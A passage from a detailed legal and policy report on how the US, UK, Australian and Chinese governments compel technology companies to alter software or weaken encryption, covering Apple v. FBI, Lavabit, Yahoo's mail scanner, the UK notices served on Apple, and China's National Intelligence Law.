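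An iPhone runs system software only if Apple has signed it, so the FBI needed Apple's signature as well as its programmers. Flame's makers had forged a Microsoft signature, but in this case a court ordered Apple itself to sign software designed to defeat Apple's own security.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order concerned only one phone. An Apple engineer, Erik Neuenschwander, explained that the company makes one version of its operating system for each model and adds a device-specific signature during installation. Once the special version existed, adapting it to another phone would take minutes. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that he would "of course" seek similar orders in other cases. The Manhattan district attorney said he had 155 to 160 locked devices he wanted to open, according to a footnote in Apple's motion, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT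 Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016).

The identifier would have stopped a thief from using a copy of the file on another iPhone, as long as Apple kept control of its signing keys. The software would have been more likely to spread through further court orders. For each one, Apple would have had to keep or rebuild the software and sign a new copy.

### Apple's objections

Apple's main argument was that a judge could not grant officials this power because Congress had already considered it and declined to grant it. The FBI had drafted a proposal to extend CALEA, but the Obama administration decided in 2015 not to pursue legislation. That August, Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote to colleagues that the mood in Congress "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack".

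Apple also claimed CALEA's protections. It described itself as an "electronic communication service" provider because iMessage and FaceTime carry messages and calls, and CALEA limits the government's power to dictate such providers' designs. That status also exposes Apple to Section 702 directives, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act uses the same definition to identify the companies that must obey them.

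On the *New York Telephone* factors, Apple pointed out that the telephone company had used the necessary equipment every day, whereas nobody had written the software the FBI wanted. Apple also doubted that the FBI needed the help, since it had not shown that it had asked other agencies. Comey admitted that changing the password to the phone's online backup account was a "mistake", because it removed the chance of getting newer data through an automatic backup.

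Apple argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also stops the government from forcing people to speak. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reports that Apple described an order to write code as compelled speech contrary to its core principles. In its reply, Apple listed the choices a programmer makes, including the language, the algorithms and the comments that explain the code. The Justice Department doubted that code written only to perform a function deserved First Amendment protection.

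American courts had already accepted that code can be speech, but they had also let the government regulate what code does. The free speech argument is stronger for Apple's signature on the software than for the code itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court that the signature expressed Apple's endorsement, so the order would make Apple vouch for software it considered dangerous. No judge ruled on either version of the argument, or on Apple's separate claim that the order denied it due process.

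### The contrary ruling in Brooklyn

A less demanding request was already before a judge in New York. Drug enforcement agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a methamphetamine dealer, in June 2014, but waited another year before seeking a warrant to search it. The phone ran iOS 7, an older version whose lock Apple could bypass without building a new operating system. Apple had given this help at least 70 times before, and it supplied the wording for the order that the government wanted. James Orenstein, the magistrate judge, did not sign it. In October 2015 he questioned whether he had the power to do so and invited Apple to respond, and the company then objected for the first time.

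Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*, refused the government's request on February 29. The government argued that the All Writs Act let courts order anything that Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein noted that, on this reading, courts could issue such orders even if every member of Congress voted against a bill to authorise them, because rejecting a bill prohibits nothing. He concluded that this would give judges a legislative power that the Constitution reserves for Congress. An order that Congress had considered and declined to authorise was therefore not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

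The government also argued that CALEA was irrelevant because it concerns communications in transit, and Feng's data was stored on a phone. Orenstein replied that other statutes cover stored data and that none of them required this help from Apple. He thought the statutes together implied a prohibition, though he called it "a close call".

His reasoning is weakest on what Congress had decided. He acknowledged that inaction alone proves little and relied on the record of proposals and hearings. But lawmakers had considered both granting the power and withholding it, and had done neither. His stronger point was that, without an agreed limit, an old procedural law could replace new legislation altogether.

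Orenstein also applied the three factors, in case a higher court disagreed with him about the statute.

| Factor | New York Telephone, 1977 | Apple in Brooklyn, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the matter | Suspects were using the company's lines | Feng owned the phone, and Apple had no part in his crime |
| Burden | Little paid work, using familiar devices | Repeated requests for work that Apple opposed and that could cost it customers' trust |
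| Need | No other discreet way to install the devices | The government had given conflicting accounts of its own ability to open iPhones |

Orenstein asked the government whether a court could also make a drug company supply drugs for lethal injections despite the company's moral objections. The government answered only that it would depend on the circumstances, which Orenstein took as a sign that the government's theory had no limit.

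### Why no higher court decided

The San Bernardino hearing was scheduled for March 22. The day before, the FBI said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California cancelled the hearing in its *Order Granting Government's Ex Parte Application to Vacate Hearing* (2016). A week later, the government reported that it had the data. Pym's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) withdrew her earlier order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

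The government had meanwhile asked a higher judge to review the Brooklyn decision. That case also became moot in April, when someone gave the government Feng's passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Orenstein's opinion is therefore the fullest public ruling on the question, but it binds no other court.

Later disclosures supported Apple's argument that the FBI did not need its help. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had been slow to ask another for help. The second unit knew of a contractor that was already about 90 percent of the way to unlocking the phone. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Azimuth Security, an Australian company, had unlocked it. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, the exploit developer whose manager sold its tools to a Russian broker.

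Because the FBI bought an exploit, Apple did not have to write the software, but iPhone customers still had a flaw that somebody else might find. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw for a government review that might have led to its disclosure, because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details.

### Lavabit's keys

Three years earlier, the government had taken a more direct approach with Lavabit, a small email company in Texas. In June 2013, prosecutors obtained an order for information about who was communicating with one account, but not the content of the messages. Court papers later revealed by mistake that the account was Edward Snowden's. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and in July the government demanded the private keys that protected connections to his service.

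Those keys protected the traffic of about 400,000 customers. Prosecutors said they would filter out all data except the target's. Levison offered to write code to collect the target's information for about $3,500, but prosecutors rejected the offer because it would not give them the data in real time and would require them to trust him. He then delivered the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in a usable form. He did so after two days and closed the company on August 8.

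In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the penalties because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court. It did not decide whether the surveillance statutes let the government demand a company's keys.

The Justice Department nevertheless cited the Lavabit ruling against Apple. In a footnote, it suggested that if Apple did not want to write the software, it could hand over its source code and signing key. The FBI's programmers could then write the software and sign it as Apple. This would weaken the compelled-speech argument, since Apple's engineers would write nothing. But it would be far more dangerous for customers, because anyone with the signing key could make approved software for every iPhone, rather than for a single phone. Apple called the possible consequences "catastrophic".

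### Yahoo's scanner and Facebook Messenger

In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming mail for information specified by US intelligence officials. Its sources, three former employees and another person familiar with the events, said that Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, had decided to comply without telling the company's security team. When the team found the program in May 2015, it thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

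Yahoo called the report misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems, which left open whether it had existed earlier. The New York Times reported, citing government officials, that a FISC judge had ordered the search. The search looked for a digital "signature" used by a foreign terrorist organisation, and Yahoo had adapted the filters it already used to detect spam and child abuse images.

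The difference matters legally because changing a filter's settings is closer to the telephone company's help in 1977 than building a new system is. It mattered less to customers, because in both accounts Yahoo examined every incoming message for the government without even its own security staff knowing. This is the best-documented case of an American company changing its software to meet a secret intelligence demand. Some employees thought Yahoo could have won a challenge to the demand, but the company had lost an earlier challenge in 2008 and did not try again.

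In August 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook was resisting the government's attempt to listen to a suspect's voice calls on Facebook Messenger in an investigation of the MS-13 gang in Fresno, California. Facebook said that the calls were end-to-end encrypted and that it could comply only by rewriting code that all its users relied on or by hacking the suspect. Prosecutors asked the judge to hold the company in contempt. Reuters reported in September that the judge had refused, but his reasons were sealed, and in February 2019 he declined to release them to the Washington Post and civil liberties groups.

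Facebook's victory suggests that at least one judge saw a limit to what the government can demand under an ordinary wiretap order. Without the judge's reasons, another company cannot tell whether Facebook won because of CALEA's exemptions, the burden of complying, or something specific to the case.

### Does "assistance" under Section 702 include redesign?

Section 702's duty to give all "assistance necessary" resembles wording that Congress added to the wiretap statute in 1970, and the Supreme Court relied on that earlier wording in *New York Telephone*. Read broadly, "assistance necessary" could include removing the encryption that keeps the government from reading a target's messages.

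Section 702 could be read more narrowly. Like the wiretap statute, it calls for a minimum of interference with the service the target receives, and the FBI lost the car case because of that same phrase. Assisting a collection also ordinarily means using what a company already has, as the telephone company did. But an interference test would not prevent a company from sending one target an altered version of an app that still worked normally. The phrase also protects only the service to the target, not the security of other customers.

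In 2017 officials told Senator Ron Wyden that they did not need the FISC's approval to include such a demand in a directive, and would have to go to the court only if the provider refused. They also said they had never asked the court to force a provider to alter its encryption under Section 702. That is reassuring about demands that providers contested up to 2017, but it does not rule out that a company agreed to one, and no comparable answer covers the years since.

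Two bills introduced on March 12, 2026 would change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would require officials to show that technical assistance is necessary, narrowly tailored to the surveillance, and not an undue burden on the provider or on customers who are not targets. A provider would not have to comply until the FISC had explicitly approved the method and issued an order describing it. The bill would also repeal the 2024 change that required more companies to help. Wyden, two Republicans and another Democrat sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which has a section on the same subject.

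The reform would matter most when a company does not want to contest a demand, because a judge would review the method even if the company was willing to help. But the bill would not forbid redesign, and the court's orders could remain secret. Neither bill became law before Section 702 lapsed in June, so the directives still in force impose the old duty to assist.

### What a company could rely on

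US law clearly bars few ways of forcing companies to change their software. The government cannot use CALEA to dictate a phone's design or to impose wiretap duties on a messaging service, and in the western states it cannot use a wiretap order in a way that disables the customer's service. It could still try other statutes, including the Defense Production Act, which it threatened to use against the AI developer Anthropic.

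A company that received a public order to write new software would have good arguments against it, especially if the order endangered customers who were not under investigation. It could cite Orenstein's ruling. The government has also twice failed to get the help it wanted from a large company that fought. But no appeals court has decided whether the All Writs Act allows such an order, or whether compelling a company to write and sign code violates the First Amendment.

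A company that receives a secret intelligence order is in a worse position. The FISC may already have decided how much help a company must give, as it may have done in Yahoo's case, and the company's lawyers might not be allowed to read the ruling. Apple could publish a letter to its customers within hours of Pym's order and gather support from security experts and other companies. Yahoo's customers learned of the scanner from former employees, more than a year after it was installed.

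## British and Australian technical capability notices, 2016 to 2026

It is unclear under US law whether the government can make a company redesign its product, but two of the United States' closest intelligence partners have passed laws granting versions of that power, Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018. Both countries call the main order a technical capability notice and can send one to an American company.

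### What a British notice can demand

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister, in practice the home secretary, give a technical capability notice to any telecommunications or postal operator, or to anyone planning to become one. The notice requires the company to keep its systems able to comply with a warrant. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to read anyone's messages.

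*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the obligations a notice can impose. A service with more than 10,000 users may have to be able to start intercepting a customer's communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, and to intercept up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once, or 4,000 people on a service with 40 million British users. The company may also have to build or modify the equipment this requires, enable the authorities to hack into devices, and tell the government about new services it is developing.

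The regulations also cover encryption. A company may have to be able to remove "electronic protection" that it applied, or that somebody applied on its behalf, "where reasonably practicable". It would not have to undo encryption that a customer added with somebody else's software. Unlike CALEA, the British text has no explicit exception for a company that lacks the information needed to decrypt. A company that has deliberately given up its customers' keys could argue that decryption is no longer practicable, and the government could answer that redesigning the service to get the keys back is practicable.

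### Approval, secrecy and foreign companies

Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and weigh the likely benefits, number of users, technical feasibility and cost. This list does not include the security of other users, although the Act's general privacy duties mention the security of telecommunications systems.

A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the notice. Under section 254 of the Act, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality by the standards of judicial review. This generally means checking whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, not remaking it. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to decide. This is still more judicial control than American officials think a similar demand under Section 702 requires.

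The company must comply, and section 255 bars it from revealing the notice's existence without the minister's permission. The government can give a notice to a company abroad, require it to do work abroad, and deliver the notice to any place in Britain where the company does business. It can go to court to enforce a notice against a foreign company if the notice concerns interception or communications data, but the Act does not let it do so for notices about hacking into devices.

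Parliament strengthened the system in April 2024 with the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. A company that objects to a notice can ask the minister to review it and need not comply in the meantime, but it now has to refrain from changes that would reduce its ability to help until the review ends. The minister can also order a company to report planned changes in advance. For example, if a messaging service plans to introduce end-to-end encryption, the government can require it to disclose the plan privately and then serve a capability notice. If the company asks for a review, it has to leave the old system running until the review ends. But the Act also makes notices expire after two years unless the minister and a commissioner renew them.

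### Apple withdraws a feature

Apple normally keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos in its own data centres, so it can decrypt this data when it receives a warrant. A customer who turns on a feature called Advanced Data Protection moves the keys for most of their iCloud data to their own devices. Apple still holds the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served Apple in January with a notice demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off. The law would have prevented Apple from naming a notice as the reason. Apple said only that it had "never built a backdoor or master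 key" and never would, The Record reported.

Turning off the feature does not create a hidden flaw, and British customers can see what they have lost. The British authorities get the kind of access they had before, to data that Apple can read, but they do not gain access to encrypted accounts in other countries.

Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied for British users by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new customers, who can no longer choose the stronger protection, but it is less clear for people who already had it. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a privacy community's digest, notes that Apple had still not set them a public deadline by late November 2026.

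### The first ruling and the American reaction

Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The home secretary asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. They listed the hearing without the parties' names, heard the arguments in private on March 14, and ruled on April 7 that the public could know who the parties were and which legal power the case concerned. They did not confirm that Apple had received a notice.

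The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claim with two individuals. They could argue in public, unlike Apple, which could not discuss the notice it was fighting.

American officials discussed the demand more openly. In February Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote that she had not known about it before the press reports, and that forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be an "egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told a British magazine that the demand was something "you hear about with China". In July the Financial Times quoted a British technology official as saying that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

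On October 1 the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued Apple a second notice within weeks, in September, this time limited to British users. It quoted two senior British figures as saying that Washington was no longer pressing for a withdrawal. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the tribunal also refused to give the campaign groups the terms of any revised notice and planned to hear their case on "assumed facts", meaning that the judges would decide the legal questions without confirming what had happened.

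Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody outside the dispute knows what "British users" means. The term could cover citizens, residents, or anyone in the country. If the reports are accurate, the narrower notice also excluded Apple's customers in countries such as Germany and Indonesia, though Gabbard had spoken only of protecting Americans.

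### What the tribunal confirmed in November 2026

Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed. In February, the British information regulator had upheld the same refusal to a member of the public because the law exempts information relating to the security services (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The home secretary argued before the tribunal that confirming the notice would damage national security.

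On November 19 the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would harm national security, and in April 2025 it had said it must accept the government's view of such harm unless that view was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. This gave the government a considerable advantage, which it lost through weak evidence and its own conduct.

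The home secretary relied on a witness statement written for the 2025 hearing. Her side said an investigation had found no government source for the newspaper reports but gave no details of the investigation. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that she produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised the press briefings. They also had a letter from two members of the US Congress, who said Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but forbidden it to go into detail with Congress. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, as quoted in Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

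The text of the notice is still secret, as are two further judgments that the tribunal issued the same day. Apple can read one of them, but the campaign groups can read neither. The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, but they did not decide which details might be made public later. A company whose notice never leaks could not use most of the reasoning that helped Apple, because the government would not have briefed newspapers about the notice.

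The tribunal also has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and the judges think they can hear the first two entirely in public. Those two are whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires.

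The second ground matters most for other products. If Apple wins on it, a British notice could still require a company to hand over data it can read, but might not stop the company from designing a service whose data it cannot read. If Apple loses, the government could treat a new form of encryption as something a company must remove.

In response to the ruling, the government told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. That is a fair description for customers whose keys Apple holds, but Apple has no such ability to maintain for customers with Advanced Data Protection. It would first have to get their keys back, a point also made in the privacy community's digest.

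### Australia's requests and notices

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, gives the authorities three instruments.

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who issues it? | Heads of police and intelligence agencies | Heads of police agencies or of ASIO, the domestic security service | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval |
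| What can it seek? | Voluntary help, including new capabilities | Help the company can already give | A new capability |

The Act applies to foreign companies and can reach an online service with a single user in Australia. It also covers businesses that develop software for such services or make components for devices. As in Britain, officials need a separate warrant to read someone's messages, and a company that reveals an order without permission commits an offence. But no judge has to approve a compulsory notice. A company facing a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The attorney-general has to consider their report but does not have to follow it.

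Australian law protects encryption more strongly than British law does. The Australian government cannot use a capability notice to make a company build a new way to remove encryption. It also cannot use any of the three instruments to make or ask a company to introduce a "systemic weakness", or to stop a company from repairing one. The blanket access that Britain reportedly wanted from Apple in January 2025 would almost certainly be unlawful under Australian law.

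The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", but does not explain how large a "class" is, so the scope of the ban is unclear. A class could mean all smartphones, all iPhones, or all iPhones running one version of the software. A weakness is not systemic if a company introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness is forbidden, however, if it creates a material risk that an unauthorised outsider could reach other people's secure information.

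A messaging company could send one suspect an update that copies messages on the phone before the app encrypts them. The government can say that the weakness exists only on that phone and that everybody else's encryption is intact. A critic can argue that the company now has a tested way of sending spyware through its update system, and that anyone who steals the software or bribes an employee could use it against somebody else. The FBI and Apple had the same disagreement in 2016 about software locked to one iPhone. Under the Australian test, the issue is how large the risk is, and the attorney-general decides that first, usually in secret.

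James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, reviewed the Act in 2020. He recommended that compulsory notices be approved by an independent body with technical advice instead of by the attorney-general or the agencies. He also wanted Parliament to clarify the ban on systemic weaknesses. His proposal would have brought Australia's approval process closer to Britain's while keeping Australia's stronger limit on what a notice can require.

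Early use of the Act was almost entirely voluntary. The government's annual reports list seven assistance requests from its start to June 2019 and 11 in the following year, with no compulsory notices of either kind. These counts cover police agencies but not ASIO, so they reveal little about intelligence work, and they are too old to show how Australia uses the Act now. The federal police later said they had used the Act in the ANOM operation.

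The compulsory powers may have had an effect even without compulsory notices. A company asked to help voluntarily knows that it may receive a notice if it refuses. It also gets legal protection for helping, and its customers are unlikely to find out that it did.

### Orders for American products

A customer who studies only US law will miss some of the governments that can order changes to an American product. Britain and Australia can each demand technical work from an American company that serves their residents, and their statutes authorise this far more clearly than the 1789 law that the FBI used against Apple. Australia bars orders that would generally weaken encryption, while Britain has no equally firm prohibition.

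The United States could also benefit from these orders. The three countries share intelligence, so the NSA might receive information that Britain obtains through a notice, even if American courts had never approved the required redesign. There is no public evidence that the United States sought this in Apple's case, and Gabbard's complaint suggests that it did not. A foreign ministry might still reasonably worry, since the second notice provoked much less American opposition than the first.

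Apple was helped in resisting by the support of the US president and vice president, and by having enough money to give up a feature in one country and sue twice. A smaller American company might have complied without anyone learning of the notice. Apple also limited the damage by turning off a cloud feature in Britain alone. A developer that ships identical software everywhere might have to change it for all its customers or leave the British market.

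The British and Australian laws apply to any covered company that serves users in those countries, including Chinese companies, so they are not a reason to choose a Chinese product instead. However, a notice would be harder to enforce against a company with no local staff or property.

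## China's National Intelligence Law and US powers compared, 2017 to 2026

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. The law has 32 short articles and never defines intelligence, whereas the British and Australian statutes set out in detail what officials can demand of a company. Western governments often cite the Chinese law when they warn against Chinese technology, although *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) describes it as partly an effort to catch up with structures that other countries built decades ago.

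### The duty to help

*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) translates Article 7 as requiring every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". They must also keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies call for this help. English translations of its verb vary between "demand", "require" and "request", but no article gives anyone a right to decline.

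The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also lets officers question people, examine files and take over communications equipment. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs the agencies faces discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights (Article 8), stay within their powers (Article 19) and compensate people who lose property by helping them (Article 25). Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that breaks the law and forbids retaliation. But Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a company contests it, and the company may have to complain to the agency that made the demand.

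China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires "strict approval procedures" before the police or state security take a company's data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* described the draft rule as a possible step towards limiting Article 14. However, the approval comes from within the state, and the final law sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for companies that refuse to cooperate.

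### Does the duty extend to spying abroad?

Tanner argues that the 2017 National Intelligence Law shifted people's obligations from "defense" to "offense". The 2014 Counterespionage Law had mainly obliged them to help stop foreign spies. Its current version (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023) still ties the duties of telecommunications and internet companies to espionage investigations. The National Intelligence Law does not tie obligations to such investigations, and its Article 10 lets intelligence agencies work abroad.

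Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, disputed this reading in 2024. He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. Help must be "in accordance with law", so China's privacy law might limit it. The law penalizes obstruction, not failure to help. Article 11 also describes intelligence defensively, as information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security or interests.

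The law doesn't define obstruction, as Tanner notes, so an official could treat a refusal as obstruction, which weakens the point about penalties. Article 11 is a better objection, but its term "interests" is broad. Suppose Indonesia's energy ministry plans to drill for gas near the Natuna Islands, in waters where China also claims rights. Chinese officials could say, without stretching the text, that the plan endangers China's interests, so the defensive reading would do little to protect the ministry.

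Daum argues more broadly that the law's text matters less than people think, because a Chinese company could hardly resist a direct request from state security whatever the statute required. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, agrees that the law confirmed an existing practice, which rests on power and custom. This seems right, so Article 7 is poor evidence of a new danger, and repealing it would not reassure anyone.

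### The opinion written for Huawei

Huawei tried to settle whether Chinese law could compel it to help with espionage by giving the US Federal Communications Commission a 37-page opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims.

Zhong Lun's first claim was that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. The National Intelligence Law doesn't mention one, but Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the question of what cooperation includes. China's Counterterrorism Law of 2015 is more specific. It requires telecommunications and internet companies to give the police and state security "technical interfaces" and help with decryption in terrorism cases. Huawei could reply that this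 law doesn't cover it because it makes equipment and doesn't run networks. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet would find that harder to argue.

The opinion also claimed that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries are outside the law's jurisdiction. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concluded that the law could cover them, but it relied on a literal reading of an English translation and did not apply Chinese rules of interpretation. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks jurisdiction hardly matters because Beijing can give the order to the parent company, which controls the subsidiary.

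Clarke mainly objected that Zhong Lun treated Chinese courts as a check on the state. "They are an arm of the state," he told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*. Huawei's side answered that companies can sue under the Administrative Procedure Law, and pointed to a public database with millions of cases against officials. Chinese companies do sue over official decisions, but the rebuttal, as Reynolds describes it, gives no example of a company challenging an intelligence demand. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that there had been no such case and that China "does not have such a litigation path". Clarke's argument is stronger, but it proves only that Beijing could compel Huawei, not that it has.

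Other lawyers gave Huawei some support. Clarke acknowledged in a blog post, reproduced in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, that his fellow scholar Jacques deLisle largely agreed with the company. The London firm Clifford Chance called Zhong Lun's analysis sound but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, one of the two lawyers who wrote Zhong Lun's opinion was a Communist Party member, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk losing their licences or going to prison. Few lawyers in Beijing could therefore have safely written the opposite opinion, though that doesn't refute Zhong Lun's analysis.

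The Federal Communications Commission rejected Huawei's case in June 2020. Its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) found that Huawei was too exposed to pressure even on a more benign reading of the law. The commission was deciding whether rural carriers could spend federal subsidies on Huawei equipment, so it had to assess a risk and did not have to prove that Huawei had spied.

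### The party's informal influence

The Chinese government can apply much of that pressure without a statute. The commission listed subsidies, state bank loans, labour unions and threats as examples. Huawei pointed out that every company operating in China, including foreign ones, must have a Communist Party committee. The commission accepted this but thought a company with its headquarters in China was more exposed because it can't leave. Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010 rather than keep censoring results, and kept the rest of its business.

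The Chinese state can also get a seat on a company's board by buying shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance says this has no effect on its business outside China. A director who answers to the state could learn what a company is able to do and pass on requests without a written order, although having such a director is not itself a backdoor.

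American companies with staff in China are also exposed. NCSC (2023), a warning from US counterintelligence officials, says Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of US firms to help with intelligence work. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, and that the Americans supervising them often knew less about the technology. Microsoft ended the arrangement within days.

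### The 48-hour rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, China has required anyone who sells a network product there to report security flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Repairing a flaw often takes weeks, so the state normally learns of it while customers are still vulnerable.

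In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. That bureau has been linked to hacking operations. In 2022 Microsoft had reported that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason.

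In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of products, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, but not how often hackers use them. An increase over one year could have other causes, and no published investigation has conclusively traced an attack to a report filed under the rule. Microsoft considers the risk serious enough to act on, and said in August 2025 that it had stopped giving sample attack code to security partners in countries with such reporting rules, including China.

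No American law requires companies to report flaws in their products to an intelligence agency, but some have done so voluntarily. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft, before releasing fixes, gave US agencies information about bugs that officials could use to protect government computers or to break into foreign ones. China's rule is worse for a foreign customer because it covers every maker and a company can't lawfully opt out.

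### The two systems side by side

The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, lists prior authorisation and reporting to parliament among the safeguards in American, British and Australian law. The table compares only the American and Chinese rules. Its American entries include Section 702, under which existing directives remained in force after the statute lapsed.

| | United States | China |
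|---|---|---|
| Who can be ordered to help? | Communications providers and, since 2024, others with access to their equipment. Courts can order other companies to assist with a case. | Any organisation or citizen |
| What can the order require? | Stored data, passing messages and "assistance". Nobody has settled whether that includes redesign. | Undefined "support, assistance and cooperation", plus decryption in terrorism cases |
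| Does a court approve it? | Yes for a warrant. For foreigners abroad, a court approves yearly rules but not each target. | No. Officials approve it internally. |
| May the company refuse? | No, unless it persuades a court | The intelligence law gives no right to refuse |
| Can it appeal? | Yes, though often in secret | It can complain to the authorities. No lawsuit against an intelligence demand is known. |
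| May it speak? | Rarely about intelligence orders, beyond rough totals. Often about ordinary court orders. | No, if the request is an intelligence secret |
| What protects foreigners? | An executive order on proportionality, and a complaints body for people from approved countries, mostly European | A general duty to respect human rights, and a privacy law |
| Who is known to have refused? | Yahoo lost in 2008, an unnamed company won in 2022, the FBI dropped its case against Apple in 2016, and Facebook won in 2018 | No Chinese company |

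The two systems are most alike in how they treat foreigners. Neither requires a judge to approve the surveillance of a particular Indonesian official. China's privacy law may let foreigners sue companies, and IAPP's *Op-ed* (2023) summarises two scholars' argument that it would have let foreign journalists sue ByteDance for improperly obtaining their data. But a successful claim against state security is much harder to imagine than one against a company for its own misconduct.

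US and Chinese powers differ most in what happens after a company objects. An American company can delay an order, sometimes win, and occasionally tell the public. A win may not last, because Congress can change the law. Microsoft won an appeal in 2016 over emails stored in Dublin, but in 2018 the CLOUD Act gave the government the power the court had denied it, though Congress had to pass that law in public. In China, a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email. Yang found no public example of a company that had resisted such a request from the Chinese authorities except by leaving the country.

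### Documented and disputed Chinese cases

Nobody has published proof that a Chinese company built a backdoor into a product for foreign customers on its government's orders, though several cases come close.

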